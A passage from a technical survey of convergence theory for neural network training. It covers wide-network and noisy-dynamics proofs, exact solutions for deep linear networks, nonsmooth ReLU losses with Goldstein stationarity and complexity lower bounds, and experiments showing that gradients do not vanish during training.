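Here L is an upper bound on the curvature in a bounded region that training stays inside, at least until the gradient falls below a chosen tolerance ε. Every factor is below 1, but their product need not go to zero. For example, the product of 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on approaches one half. Wang therefore concludes only that GD reaches a point where the gradient is at most ε.

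A companion theorem states that any stationary point outside the zero-volume set is a global minimum. GD could still converge to a stationary point inside that set without ever entering the set. The two-weight network does this from a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The weights shrink towards the saddle at the origin, and a² + b² tends to zero but stays positive. In that network, only starts with a = −b converge to the saddle, and a random start has probability zero of being one of them. For larger networks, the theorem doesn't rule out that many starts converge to stationary points inside the set.

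The theorem may also require a very small step size. In the worst case it allows, the region has a radius of about 4f(w₀)/ε for step sizes up to 1/L, which is 4,000 for a starting loss of 10 and ε = 0.01. The bound on L is a polynomial in this radius. Wang argues that under standard initialisation the step size depends on the depth and the narrower side of each weight matrix, not on the largest width, but does not specify the exponent.

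Wang and Gu use an earlier version of this framework to prove that GD can slow down when training inputs lie close together, as in the example with the two similar inputs. When they fine-tuned Llama language models with up to 13 billion weights, examples chosen to lie further apart brought the training loss down faster than randomly chosen ones.

Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, replaces gradient descent with gradient flow and requires only nM weights to fit n examples with M outputs each. The theorem assumes piecewise polynomial activation functions, with extensions to ReLU and sigmoid units. For almost every initialization and dataset, the error at any time t up to T is at most e^(−λt) times its initial value, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix K over that period.

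Jakhmola describes this as convergence to a global minimum, but the bound does not establish that, because λ may shrink as T grows. Almost any falling loss satisfies such a bound for a limited time. For example, a loss that drops from 1 to 0.5 and stays there is below e^(−0.0069t) until t = 100, and with a smaller rate the bound holds for longer.

In experiments with n = 1,000 random examples and M = 50 outputs, the fall in loss became closer to exponential as the networks grew from about 30,000 weights to 200,000, past the threshold nM = 50,000. This supports the role of the threshold at a step size of 0.00001, but doesn't repair the theorem.

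Tsipory and colleagues study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with random noise added to every weight and a pull towards zero that matches the starting distribution. A temperature 1/β sets the strength of the noise. Their key inequality, which comes from the second law of thermodynamics, limits how far the distribution of the weights can drift from where it began. Roughly, an event with probability p at the start has probability at most C·p^(1/(β+1)) at any later time, for some constant C.

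The goal is to avoid a small eigenvalue of K. In a wide network, the probability of one at initialization is at most about e^(−cm/(n ln n)) for some constant c, so it stays unlikely as long as the width m is well above βn. The eigenvalue stays positive in nearly every run, even though the weights may move far from their starting point.

The noise, however, keeps the loss from reaching zero. Under the standard parametrisation, the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. A low floor therefore needs a large β, which needs a width of order n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks. Both exceed the earlier requirements of n^(5/3)/d and n². For one hidden layer, switching the noise off at a set time and continuing with gradient flow brings the loss to zero with high probability.

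Tsipory and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer at several noise levels. The final loss was proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. In the noisy runs, the gradients of the outputs turned far from their starting directions, so training wasn't lazy in the usual sense. But noise alone can do this by replacing one random set of weights with another, without the network learning anything useful. The proof also depends on the distribution of weights staying close to the starting one, and the paper leaves open whether noise promotes feature learning.

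| Proof | What replaces extreme width | Size still required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Analytic units, a bounded region | One layer with more than nd units | GD reaches a gradient of at most ε |
| Jakhmola | Gradient flow, piecewise polynomial units | At least nM weights | An exponential bound up to a fixed time |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Injected noise and a pull towards zero | Width of order n² or n³ | Expected loss falls exponentially to a positive floor |

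All three proofs use squared error, and none covers SGD or Adam. Whatever the activation or noise, they are also limited by the rank of K, which can't exceed the number of weights. K therefore has a zero eigenvalue whenever the network has fewer weights than outputs to fit. The larger Pythia model that Islamov and colleagues tested had about 16 training tokens per weight. Even counting each token as a single output, at least 93% of the eigenvalues of K would be zero.

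## Deep linear networks: solving a simpler model exactly

The theorems about very wide networks allow nonlinear units, but most rule out feature learning. Deep linear networks, the kind in Kawaguchi's theorem, have no nonlinear units. Nobody would use one in practice, but its features change during training, and with a few more assumptions an exact formula describes the entire training run.

### One equation per component

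Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived an exact formula for how a linear network with one hidden layer learns under squared error. They assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength given by its singular value s. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

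Saxe and colleagues also assume very small steps, so that GD becomes gradient flow, and starting weights that line up with the task. Each component then has its own direction in the hidden layer and doesn't affect the others. If a is a component's weight into the hidden layer and b its weight out, then

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ = 1/η. These are the equations of the smallest deep network from earlier sections, with a target of s instead of 1. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab, the amount of the component learned so far, obeys

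τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The right side is close to zero both when u is tiny and when u is near s, so u follows an S-shaped curve. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from u₀ to u:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

With τ = 1 and a starting value of u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 3 is half learned at t = ln(2,999)/6 ≈ 1.33, and a component of strength 1 at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. The table shows both components over time in the same network.

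| t | Strong component learned | Weak component learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.03 |

Without a hidden layer, both components would be half learned at t ≈ 0.69. The hidden layer delays them because a scales the gradient of b and b scales the gradient of a, so neither grows quickly while both are small. The delay is longer for weaker components, and a smaller initial value u₀ increases the time between stages. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-learned times are 2.49 and 6.91, and the loss has a long flat stretch between them.

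### From aligned to random starts

Finding the aligned starting weights requires a singular value decomposition of the task, which already gives the solution. Real training starts from random weights, but small random weights line up with the task on their own. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that small weights grow like e^(st) along a component of strength s. If they start at 0.001, then by the time the weights along a component of strength 3 have grown a thousandfold, to about 1, those along a component of strength 1 have grown only tenfold, to 0.01. The network has then essentially learned one component, and it stays near a saddle until the next one grows.

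*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a version of this picture for very small initial weights. Each plateau in the loss corresponds to a version of the task matrix that keeps only its strongest components, and the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial weight scale.

The stages separate only if the strengths differ enough. If the two strengths were 3 and 2.9, the second set of weights would have reached about 0.8 when the first reached 1, and the stages would merge. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, also describes a starting point from which the components evolve independently but the network still doesn't learn them in sequence. Even while its loss has barely changed, a deep linear network can already classify inputs as the fully trained network would, according to *The Accuracy Well* (2026).

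### Stages in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a network of tanh units trained to map 32 input patterns to properties generated from a branching tree. The nonlinear network learned the components in the predicted order, following similar S-shaped curves. They warned that the match was probably specific to the task. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so the formula should describe early training best.

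Other researchers have seen learning happen in stages in networks closer to practical ones. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) tracked ResNets trained on unlabelled images with three common methods. The eigenvalues of a network's embeddings measure how much it uses each output direction. Even with standard starting weights and settings, these eigenvalues split into a group that had grown and a group that had not.

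Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested a looser prediction, that a network learns a linear rule before anything more complicated. They trained a convolutional network to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, and compared it with the best linear classifier at the point in training when their accuracies matched. The linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information that the network's predictions gave about the labels. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for 31%. This supports the idea that networks learn simple rules before complex ones, but it doesn't test the equation for u.

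Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) review a more quantitative test in *Position*. A two-layer ReLU network learned many parity tasks, some of which appeared more often than others. A linear model with a pair of weights per task predicted when the network would learn each one, with the more frequent tasks first. The researchers gave the linear model the correct feature for each task and calibrated it on the first task, so the test covered the timing of the remaining tasks, not how the network finds features.

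Zhang and colleagues found that ReLU, convolutional and simple attention networks also learn in stages, adding a few hidden units, convolution filters or attention heads at a time. In a linear network, the stages come from differences in strength between components, as in Saxe's equation, but in linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, they come from differences in starting size between heads, because the head that starts largest grows much faster than the rest. Making the strengths equal removes every plateau but the first in a linear network, whereas it only shortens the plateaus in linear attention. Using more heads also shortens the plateaus in linear attention, while using more hidden units in a linear network has little effect.

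Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in stages. Two-layer tanh networks with small weights begin by learning one direction, as the linear theory predicts, but Zhang and colleagues expect that they generally don't continue learning in stages, because tanh units with proportional weights don't behave like a single unit.

Depth lengthens the first plateau in linear networks and in some nonlinear ones. In the linear examples from the section on local minima, GD took 40 steps with two weights and nearly 1,000 with three. Halving the starting weights adds about 7 steps in the first case and doubles the number in the second. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the same scaling for networks with smooth units such as tanh and GELU. The scaling depends on how many layers start small, and the total depth changes only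 the constants.

They also prove that when a network has a single output and its target is built from several nonlinear features, those features begin to grow together, in fixed proportions. This is consistent with the linear case, where a network with one output has only one component to learn. But the proof covers only the first plateau. For ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16, this guarantees a factor of only 2. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that learning happens in stages throughout training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

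The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. Under an idealised Muon without momentum, a and b both grow at speed 1 whatever the component's strength, so u = t² and the component is complete at t = √s. The component of strength 1 finishes at t = 1, before the one of strength 3 at t = 1.73. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, checked whether this difference appears in a convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the label, then tested the network on images whose pixel pointed to a different digit. The network mostly classified these images by the digit after training with SGD and by the pixel after training with Muon. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage, as expected if brightness acts like the strength of a component.

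### A convergence proof with real steps

Saxe's formula describes gradient flow from special initial weights. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence for ordinary gradient descent at any depth, again with squared error and whitened inputs. Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Let W be the product of all the layers, Φ the target matrix for W, and σ the smallest singular value of Φ. The theorem puts two conditions on the initial weights.

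- Neighbouring layers are nearly balanced: Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ and WⱼWⱼᵀ differ very little.
- The product W starts within a distance σ − c of Φ, for some c > 0.

The two-weight network with loss f = (ab − 1)²/2 shows what each condition does. Here Φ is 1, so the second condition requires ab ≥ c. Because ½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)f and a² + b² is at least 2ab, the PL inequality holds with μ = 2c. It continues to hold as long as the loss falls, because ab then gets no further from 1. The condition excludes the start a = 0.5, b = −0.5, which leads to the saddle at the origin. Balance means that a² and b² are nearly equal, which limits the curvature. At a = 100 and b = 0.005, the product is 0.5, but the curvature is about 10,000, so GD diverges unless its steps are tiny.

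For N layers, the proof shows that each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηc^(2(N−1)/N). For two weights that both start at 0.71, c is 0.5 and the theorem allows η to be at most 0.0000025. At that step size, it guarantees a 1,000-fold reduction in the loss after 5.4 million steps, whereas gradient descent with η = 0.1 achieves the same reduction in 20 steps.

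The condition on distance also rules out most staged learning. In the example with strengths 3 and 1, σ is 1 and a start near zero lies 3.16 from Φ. Gradient flow enters the region the theorem covers at t ≈ 1.74, when it has already learned 92% of the strong component. The weights can start near zero only when there is a single output, and therefore a single component. For that case, Arora and colleagues prove convergence from a random balanced start, with a probability that can be close to one half. They left open whether GD converges efficiently when the layers start from independent random weights, as they do in practice.

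Balancing the starting weights also helped when a ReLU network was trained on handwritten digits using SGD and cross-entropy, neither of which the theorem covers. Training was faster and less sensitive to the size of the starting weights.

### Simplifying the data

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear units and idealise the data. In a single-index model, the inputs x are Gaussian and the target is y = g(v·x), where v is one hidden direction and g is some curve. A multi-index model has a few such directions. A network has to find these directions to learn the target well, so feature learning has a precise meaning in these models.

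Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks learn targets that depend on only a few hidden directions in the input from fewer examples than kernel methods, because the networks adapt their features to those directions. With 1,000 inputs, a general cubic polynomial has about 168 million coefficients, and a kernel with no preferred direction has to allow for all of them. If the target depends on a single direction v, a network that finds v needs only its 1,000 entries and the shape of one curve.

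How hard it is to find v depends on g. In a network with very small weights, the first signal is the average of y·x. If g(z) = z³, this average is 3v, which points in the hidden direction. If g(z) = z² − 1, the average is zero, and Rawal and DeWeese's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a nonzero signal.

A network learns the directions of some targets one after another. For y = z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two coordinates of x, the average of y·x points only along the first. Once the network has units that respond to z₁, the product z₁z₂ produces a signal along the second. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) cites a proof by Abbe and colleagues that, for one multi-index model with restricted inputs, SGD moves from saddle to saddle in this way and learns increasingly complex functions.

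Real data lack most of the properties these proofs assume. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution completely, so Gaussian inputs have no edges, objects or grammar. Rawal and DeWeese allow a wider class of inputs, but they require the average input, given its value along a hidden direction, to change linearly with that value. Inputs that follow a curve, such as (z, z² − 1), break this condition. The proofs also assume that the target depends on only a few directions in input space, which is unrealistic for images. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes the image along many directions in pixel space but leaves the label the same, so the label can't depend on just a few of them.

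### The objection that these are toys

Nam and colleagues, who want theorists to solve linear models before nonlinear ones, concede that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear units, but argue that nobody has yet found the limits of linear models. They point to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after fitting its training data. Researchers first attributed this to the unusual datasets, but have since used a linear model to explain it as a late change from lazy training to feature learning. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom in physics and value them because they show what to look for in realistic networks. The review *Neural networks* (2023) argues that deep linear models are also useful in practice, because some design choices that work for them in self-supervised learning also work for nonlinear models.

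The reply is convincing where the model made a prediction that could have failed. In the Muon experiment, for example, the theory predicted that changing the optimizer would change which feature dominates, and it did. A plateau in a loss curve is much weaker evidence, because either differences between components or differences between units can produce one. In the simple models, changing the width or the component strengths can distinguish these causes.

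These results do not prove that nonlinear networks converge. Saxe's formula gives the time to learn each component from the singular values of the task, but nobody knows what the corresponding components are for a language model.

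## ReLU networks without smoothness: weak assumptions and weak conclusions

Theorists who study deep linear networks drop the nonlinear units to get exact formulas. Others keep these units and assume only what practically every network satisfies. Their theorems apply to real networks but have weak conclusions, and lower bounds show that much of this weakness is unavoidable.

### What a kink does to the descent lemma

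The output of a ReLU unit, max(0, x), has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Take a network with one weight w, one ReLU unit and a single training example whose input and target are both 1. Its loss is

f(w) = (max(0, w) − 1)²/2

The slope is 0 to the left of zero and −1 just to the right. Between w = −0.001 and w = 0.001 it changes by about 1 over a distance of 0.002, so smoothness requires an L of at least about 500. Closer pairs of points require larger values of L, without limit. Confining the weights to a bounded region gives the smallest deep network a finite L, but it doesn't help here because the slope still jumps at w = 0. Relaxed smoothness also fails, because the gradient near the kink is never much longer than 1.

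A larger network has a kink wherever the input to some unit crosses zero on some training example. With 50,000 training examples, a first layer of 1,000 units creates 50 million of these kink surfaces in weight space. Training almost never lands exactly on one, but a single step can cross many.

*Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that on the loss |x|, whose only kink is at zero, GD with a fixed step size η eventually alternates between cη and −(1 − c)η for some c between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.3, x alternates between 0.03 and −0.07, and the loss rises at every second step. The sharpness is zero at both points, so comparing it with 2/η does not predict this oscillation.

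### Generalised gradients and tame functions

A function has no gradient at a kink, so theorists use the Clarke subdifferential, which is the set of all limits of gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at x = 0, it is the interval from −1 to 1. A point is stationary in the generalised sense if this set contains zero. The point x = 0 is therefore stationary for |x|, and also for −|x|, where it is a maximum.

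This definition is useless for some functions. For example, one function of one variable has a slope that never exceeds 1 and a Clarke subdifferential equal to the whole unit interval at every point, so every point counts as stationary. Restricting attention to tame functions excludes such cases. The graph of a tame function splits into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. The graph of |x| has three pieces, two half-lines and the point between them. The sine function on the whole line is not tame because it crosses zero infinitely often.

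Deep networks are tame because they are built from tame functions. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe the graph of a ReLU unit, and sums, products and compositions of such functions have graphs of the same kind. Cross-entropy also uses exponentials and logarithms, and a theorem by Wilkie shows that functions built with these are still tame. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) reviews deep networks from this point of view.

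Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, proved convergence for SGD that uses any element of the Clarke subdifferential as its gradient. Their assumptions are:

- The loss is tame and has a finite slope limit on every bounded region.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with η = 1/k at step k.
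- The noise is zero on average, and its variance is bounded wherever the weights are bounded.
- The weights stay bounded throughout the run.

With probability 1, every limit point of the weights is then stationary in the generalised sense, and the loss converges to some value. The theorem covers feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks with the usual units and losses.

The proof compares training with a continuous path that always moves against a generalised gradient. Training follows such a path more closely as the steps shrink. Tameness guarantees that the loss falls along the path until the path reaches a stationary point. The difficult case is a path that runs along a kink, where the generalised gradient has many values. For the loss |a| − b, the kink is the line a = 0, and the generalised gradients there are all the pairs (g, −1) with g between −1 and 1. They differ only in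 the component across the kink, so they all give the same slope, −1, along it. If a limit point were not stationary, the loss would keep falling from there, which contradicts the convergence of the loss.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no convergence rate. With η = 1/k, the step sizes add up to about 14 after a million steps and 21 after a billion. A constant η of 0.1 reaches those totals in 144 and 213 steps.

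The theorem also gives no bound on the loss. If the one-unit network starts at w = −1, its gradient is zero, so it never moves and its loss stays at ½. This outcome satisfies the theorem because w = −1 is a stationary point. The point w = 0 is stationary too, because the Clarke subdifferential there is [−1, 0], which contains 0, although a small move to the right lowers the loss.

The conclusion concerns an endless run with shrinking step sizes, but engineers train for a limited time with constant or scheduled steps. The assumption of bounded weights can also fail, as it does in logistic regression on separable data. Davis and colleagues show how to keep the weights bounded with a constraint or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights.

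Software doesn't always compute an element of the Clarke subdifferential. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that assigns slope 0 to a ReLU unit at zero returns a slope of 0 for the whole expression at x = 0. Later theorems use a larger set of generalised gradients that includes such values, so more points count as stationary. *Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-type Methods with Communication Compression for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) takes this approach, but still requires step sizes that shrink to zero.

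*Reachability of gradient descent* (2025) cites a preprint that may have closed one gap. The preprint proves that bounded runs on tame functions with a limited slope converge to a single point when the step sizes shrink like 1/k.

### Why no general rate exists

If a loss is smooth, a small gradient is guaranteed after a known number of steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* that no algorithm can have this guarantee without smoothness, even if the slope is bounded. The slope of |x − c|, for example, is 1 or −1 everywhere except at c, so it does not shrink as x approaches c. An algorithm designed for this formula could calculate c, so the proof uses zigzag functions that agree at every point the algorithm has tested but have different stationary points.

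A weaker goal is to get close to a stationary point, as GD does on |x|. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) proves that this is also infeasible in high dimensions. For some constants c and C, every algorithm and every number of steps T, there is a function of d weights with slope at most C on which all T points the algorithm visits are likely to stay at least c away from any point with a generalised gradient of length c or less. The probability of this is at least 1 − CT·e^(−cd). If c were 0.01, a guarantee for 10,000 weights would need on the order of 10⁴³ steps. The result holds even if the algorithm makes random choices and uses any local information, including higher derivatives.

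The hard function looks like a funnel almost everywhere. A narrow channel starts near the funnel's axis and runs in a hidden direction to a flat area that contains all the nearly stationary points. In high dimensions the channel occupies a negligible share of the space, so an algorithm almost never finds it.

Kornowski and Shamir build this function from linear functions, lengths and maxima, so it is tame and the theorem of Davis and colleagues applies to it. But a run may need exponentially many steps before the theorem's guarantee is useful in practice. Any bound on the number of steps for tame functions must therefore depend on the particular function's geometry or grow exponentially with d. *On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions* (2026) studies rates for functions described by polynomials. A trained network's loss may be much easier to optimize than the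 funnel, but tameness alone doesn't guarantee this.

Smoothing the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights removes the kinks, but the resulting smoothness constant L grows like √d, where d is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is a factor of 1,000. Kornowski and Shamir prove that, under mild assumptions, no efficient smoothing method does substantially better.

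### Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues found a weaker target that allows convergence rates, based on Goldstein's 1977 definition. A point is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance δ of it has length at most ε.

For |x|, the neighbourhood of radius δ = 0.02 around x = 0.01 contains points on both sides of zero. Their gradients of 1 and −1 average to zero, so x = 0.01 counts as approximately stationary. At x = 0.03 every gradient in the neighbourhood is 1, so that point does not. For an L-smooth loss, this condition is nearly the usual one, since a small average gradient over a neighbourhood of radius ε/(3L) implies a small gradient at the point itself.

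Goldstein stationary points need not be close to any stationary point. The function e^x·cos y has no stationary points, because its gradient has length e^x, which is never zero. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0, 0) and (−1, 0) at (0, π). These average to zero, so the midpoint (0, π/2) is Goldstein stationary with δ = π/2, although every gradient within that distance is longer than 0.2. Kornowski and Shamir object that in some cases a Goldstein stationary point does not resemble a stationary point in any intuitive sense.

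The rates come from a two-level search. If the shortest average of nearby gradients is longer than ε, then moving a distance δ against it lowers the loss by at least δε, which can happen at most (f(w0) − f*)/(δε) times. The harder part is finding such a direction, which Zhang and colleagues do as follows, where G is the largest slope.

1. Start with m equal to the gradient at w, and try a step of length δ against m.
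2. If the loss falls by at least δ‖m‖/4, accept the step and start again from the new point.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient at a random point on the attempted step and mix it into m. The loss fell less than m predicted, so this gradient tends to disagree with m, and the mixture is shorter on average.
4. Stop when m is no longer than ε.

For the loss |x| with x = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the first attempted step ends at −0.01, where the loss is the same. A random point on that step has gradient −1 with probability ½. When it does, the prescribed mixing weight is ½, so m becomes 0 and the search stops.

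Each direction takes on the order of G²/ε² gradients, so the total is of order

(f(w0) − f*)·G²/(δε³)

whatever the number of weights. With noisy gradients, Zhang and colleagues needed order 1/(δε⁴).

### Momentum and clipping from a proof

*Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, 2023) lowered the rate for noisy gradients to 1/(δε³) and proved it optimal. Its method evaluates each gradient at a random point on the step just taken, which is called random scaling (see the next section). If s is the step and g is the gradient at that point, the expected value of g·s is exactly the change in the loss, even if the loss is not smooth.

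The algorithm has to choose s before it sees g. Online learning, the framework Kingma and Ba used for Adam, provides methods for this. Over T steps of length at most D, they do at most DG√T worse than the best fixed step in hindsight, for any sequence of gradients. If the average gradient over a block of T steps were large, a fixed step against it would have lowered the loss a lot, and the algorithm would have done nearly as well. The loss is bounded below, so most blocks must have a small average gradient. With D = δ/T, all points in a block lie within δ of their average position, so that position is Goldstein stationary when the block's average gradient is small.

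For K blocks, the mean length of the block averages is at most

(f(w0) − f*)/(Kδ) + G/√T

plus a noise term that also shrinks like 1/√T. With a loss gap of 10, G = 1 and δ = ε = 0.1, this suggests about 1,000 blocks of 100 steps. The theorem's constants raise the total from 100,000 to about 12.5 million.

The resulting update is s ← clip(s − ηg), which resembles SGD with momentum and clipping. For smooth losses, momentum and clipping can't improve much on the worst case of plain SGD, but without smoothness both follow directly from the proof.

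The numerical settings in theory and practice match less closely. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with their version of the method for noisy gradients, which equalled SGD with momentum and beat Adam in test accuracy. They used a momentum of 0.9 and step sizes of up to 0.1, but for δ = ε = 0.1 and G = 1, their theorem requires a momentum of 0.9998 and step sizes below 0.000001.

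The rates also require a fixed limit G on the slope, an assumption that Davis and colleagues avoided. Even the smallest deep network violates it unless its weights are bounded.

### The cost of removing smoothness and randomness

*The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026) shows that exact gradients do not allow a faster rate, a question Cutkosky and colleagues had left open. The hard function has the same structure as the two-level search. Its coordinates form about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² each, and an algorithm has to uncover them in order.

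| Loss | Target | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Gradient at most ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Slope at most G | Gradient at most ε | No finite bound | No finite bound |
| Slope at most G | Within δ of such a point | Exponential in d | Exponential in d |
| Slope at most G | (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary | 1/(δε³) | 1/(δε³) |

With δ = ε, the last row becomes 1/ε⁴, the rate of SGD on a smooth loss.

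The fast rates depend on the random points. Ding and Yuan (2026) proved in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* that an algorithm without random choices needs a number of steps exponential in d to reach fine accuracy. With slope and loss gap at most 1, δ = ½ and ε = ⅛, it needs at least about 3.5^((d−2)/2) steps, or 10²⁷ for 102 weights. They note that Kornowski proved a similar bound at the same time in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026). Ordinary GD evaluates its gradient at the weights and makes no random choices, so the fast rates don't apply to it.

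Theorists have since relaxed the target further by allowing gradients from any distance, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance. Kornowski lists analyses of Adam and of spectral optimizers that use this version, and proves the best possible rate for it, which again is the same with and without noise. *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* (2026) extends the method of Cutkosky and colleagues to losses with an added penalty or constraint.

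### Gradients that stay large

*Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured whether gradients vanish in training at a larger scale. The experiment trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the standard schedule, which starts with a learning rate of η = 0.1 and divides it by 10 every 30 epochs. Within each stage, the training loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly constant.

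The researchers then tested several explanations. Smaller constant step sizes increased the gradient norm. Extending a run with η = 0.01 to 300 epochs brought no clear progress after about epoch 50. A Transformer-XL language model trained on Wikipedia text behaved the same way. Measurement error was not the cause either, because the estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew to about 160,000 images, then leveled off.

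On CIFAR-10 the gradient did go to zero. The network fits that dataset almost perfectly, and a cross-entropy loss near zero forces the gradient to be small as long as the weights are bounded. Training can therefore reach a stationary point, as classical theory predicts, when the network interpolates its data, but it did not for the two models that didn't fit theirs.

This behaviour can also occur on smooth functions. On 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂, GD with η = 0.04, twice the limit 2/L, ended up cycling among a few points, and the gradient never vanished.

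A run like this can still stay near a Goldstein stationary point. Plain SGD with a fixed step size η moves the weights by −ηg at each step, where g is the batch gradient, so the norm of the average batch gradient over T steps is the net distance moved divided by ηT. If the weights stay within a distance of 1 from some point for 100,000 steps at η = 0.01, that norm is at most 0.002. Apart from batch noise, the point is Goldstein stationary for δ = 1 with tolerance 0.002, however large the individual gradients are.

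### Weights that move while their distribution settles

Zhang and colleagues propose describing training by the distribution of the weights over time. A distribution is invariant if a training step leaves it unchanged. The run on |x| spends half its time at cη and half at −(1 − c)η. Each step swaps the two points, so the distribution is invariant. The average loss is η/2 for every c, while the gradient always has length 1.

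Their main theorem states that, for SGD with weight decay and cross-entropy, the loss change per step, averaged over n steps, shrinks like 1/√n. It does not assume smoothness or interpolation. Much of the result follows just from the loss being bounded. If the loss always lies between 0 and 10, its net change over a million steps is at most 10, or an average of 0.00001 per step. The harder part is proving that the weights stay bounded.

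For networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's inputs using the current batch, the theorem does this by requiring very small starting weights. For networks of three or more layers with ReLU units and inputs of length at most 1, this condition keeps the output below γ, the strength of the weight decay, throughout training. At a typical γ of 0.0001, such a network assigns nearly equal probability to every class and learns almost nothing. A second theorem replaces this condition with a much milder one, but requires batch normalisation in the last layer.

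Another theorem explains why cutting the step size η lowers a loss that has levelled off. If the distribution is invariant but not confined to stationary points, one step with a small enough η lowers the expected loss. The theorem covers only the first step after the cut, but in the example of |x|, a tenfold cut in η eventually lowers the average loss tenfold.

Invariance also connects these results to the edge of stability. If the expected loss doesn't change, the gain from following the gradient must equal the loss from curvature:

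η‖∇f‖² ≈ η²·h·E‖g‖²/2

where h is the curvature along the step. With full batches, g is ∇f and h comes out as 2/η. With η and E‖g‖² fixed, longer gradients go with higher curvature, the pattern behind relaxed smoothness. Zhang and colleagues describe their version of this argument as heuristic.

They do not prove that the distribution of the weights fully converges. For some systems that stay in a bounded region, time averages never converge, and the general theorem guarantees only that the distribution approaches an invariant one along a subsequence of steps. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) adds that the limit can depend on the starting weights, but that some properties of the function the network computes can settle to the same distribution from every start. In the |x| example, the average loss is η/2 wherever the run begins, although the two points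 it alternates between depend on the start.

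## Measuring whether the inequalities inside the proofs hold

The theorems for tame functions cover nearly every network because they assume so little, but for the same reason their guarantees are weak. Tran and colleagues instead started from the standard proofs for convex and smooth losses and measured whether the inequalities used in them hold during training, because these inequalities can hold even when the proofs' assumptions fail.

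Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. They also trained two language models for a million steps each. They trained BERT, which has about 110 million weights, on the web-text collection C4, and GPT-2, which has 124 million, on the Pile, a mixed text collection. They ran each task with SGD with momentum and, separately, with AdamW.

### Convexity along the training path

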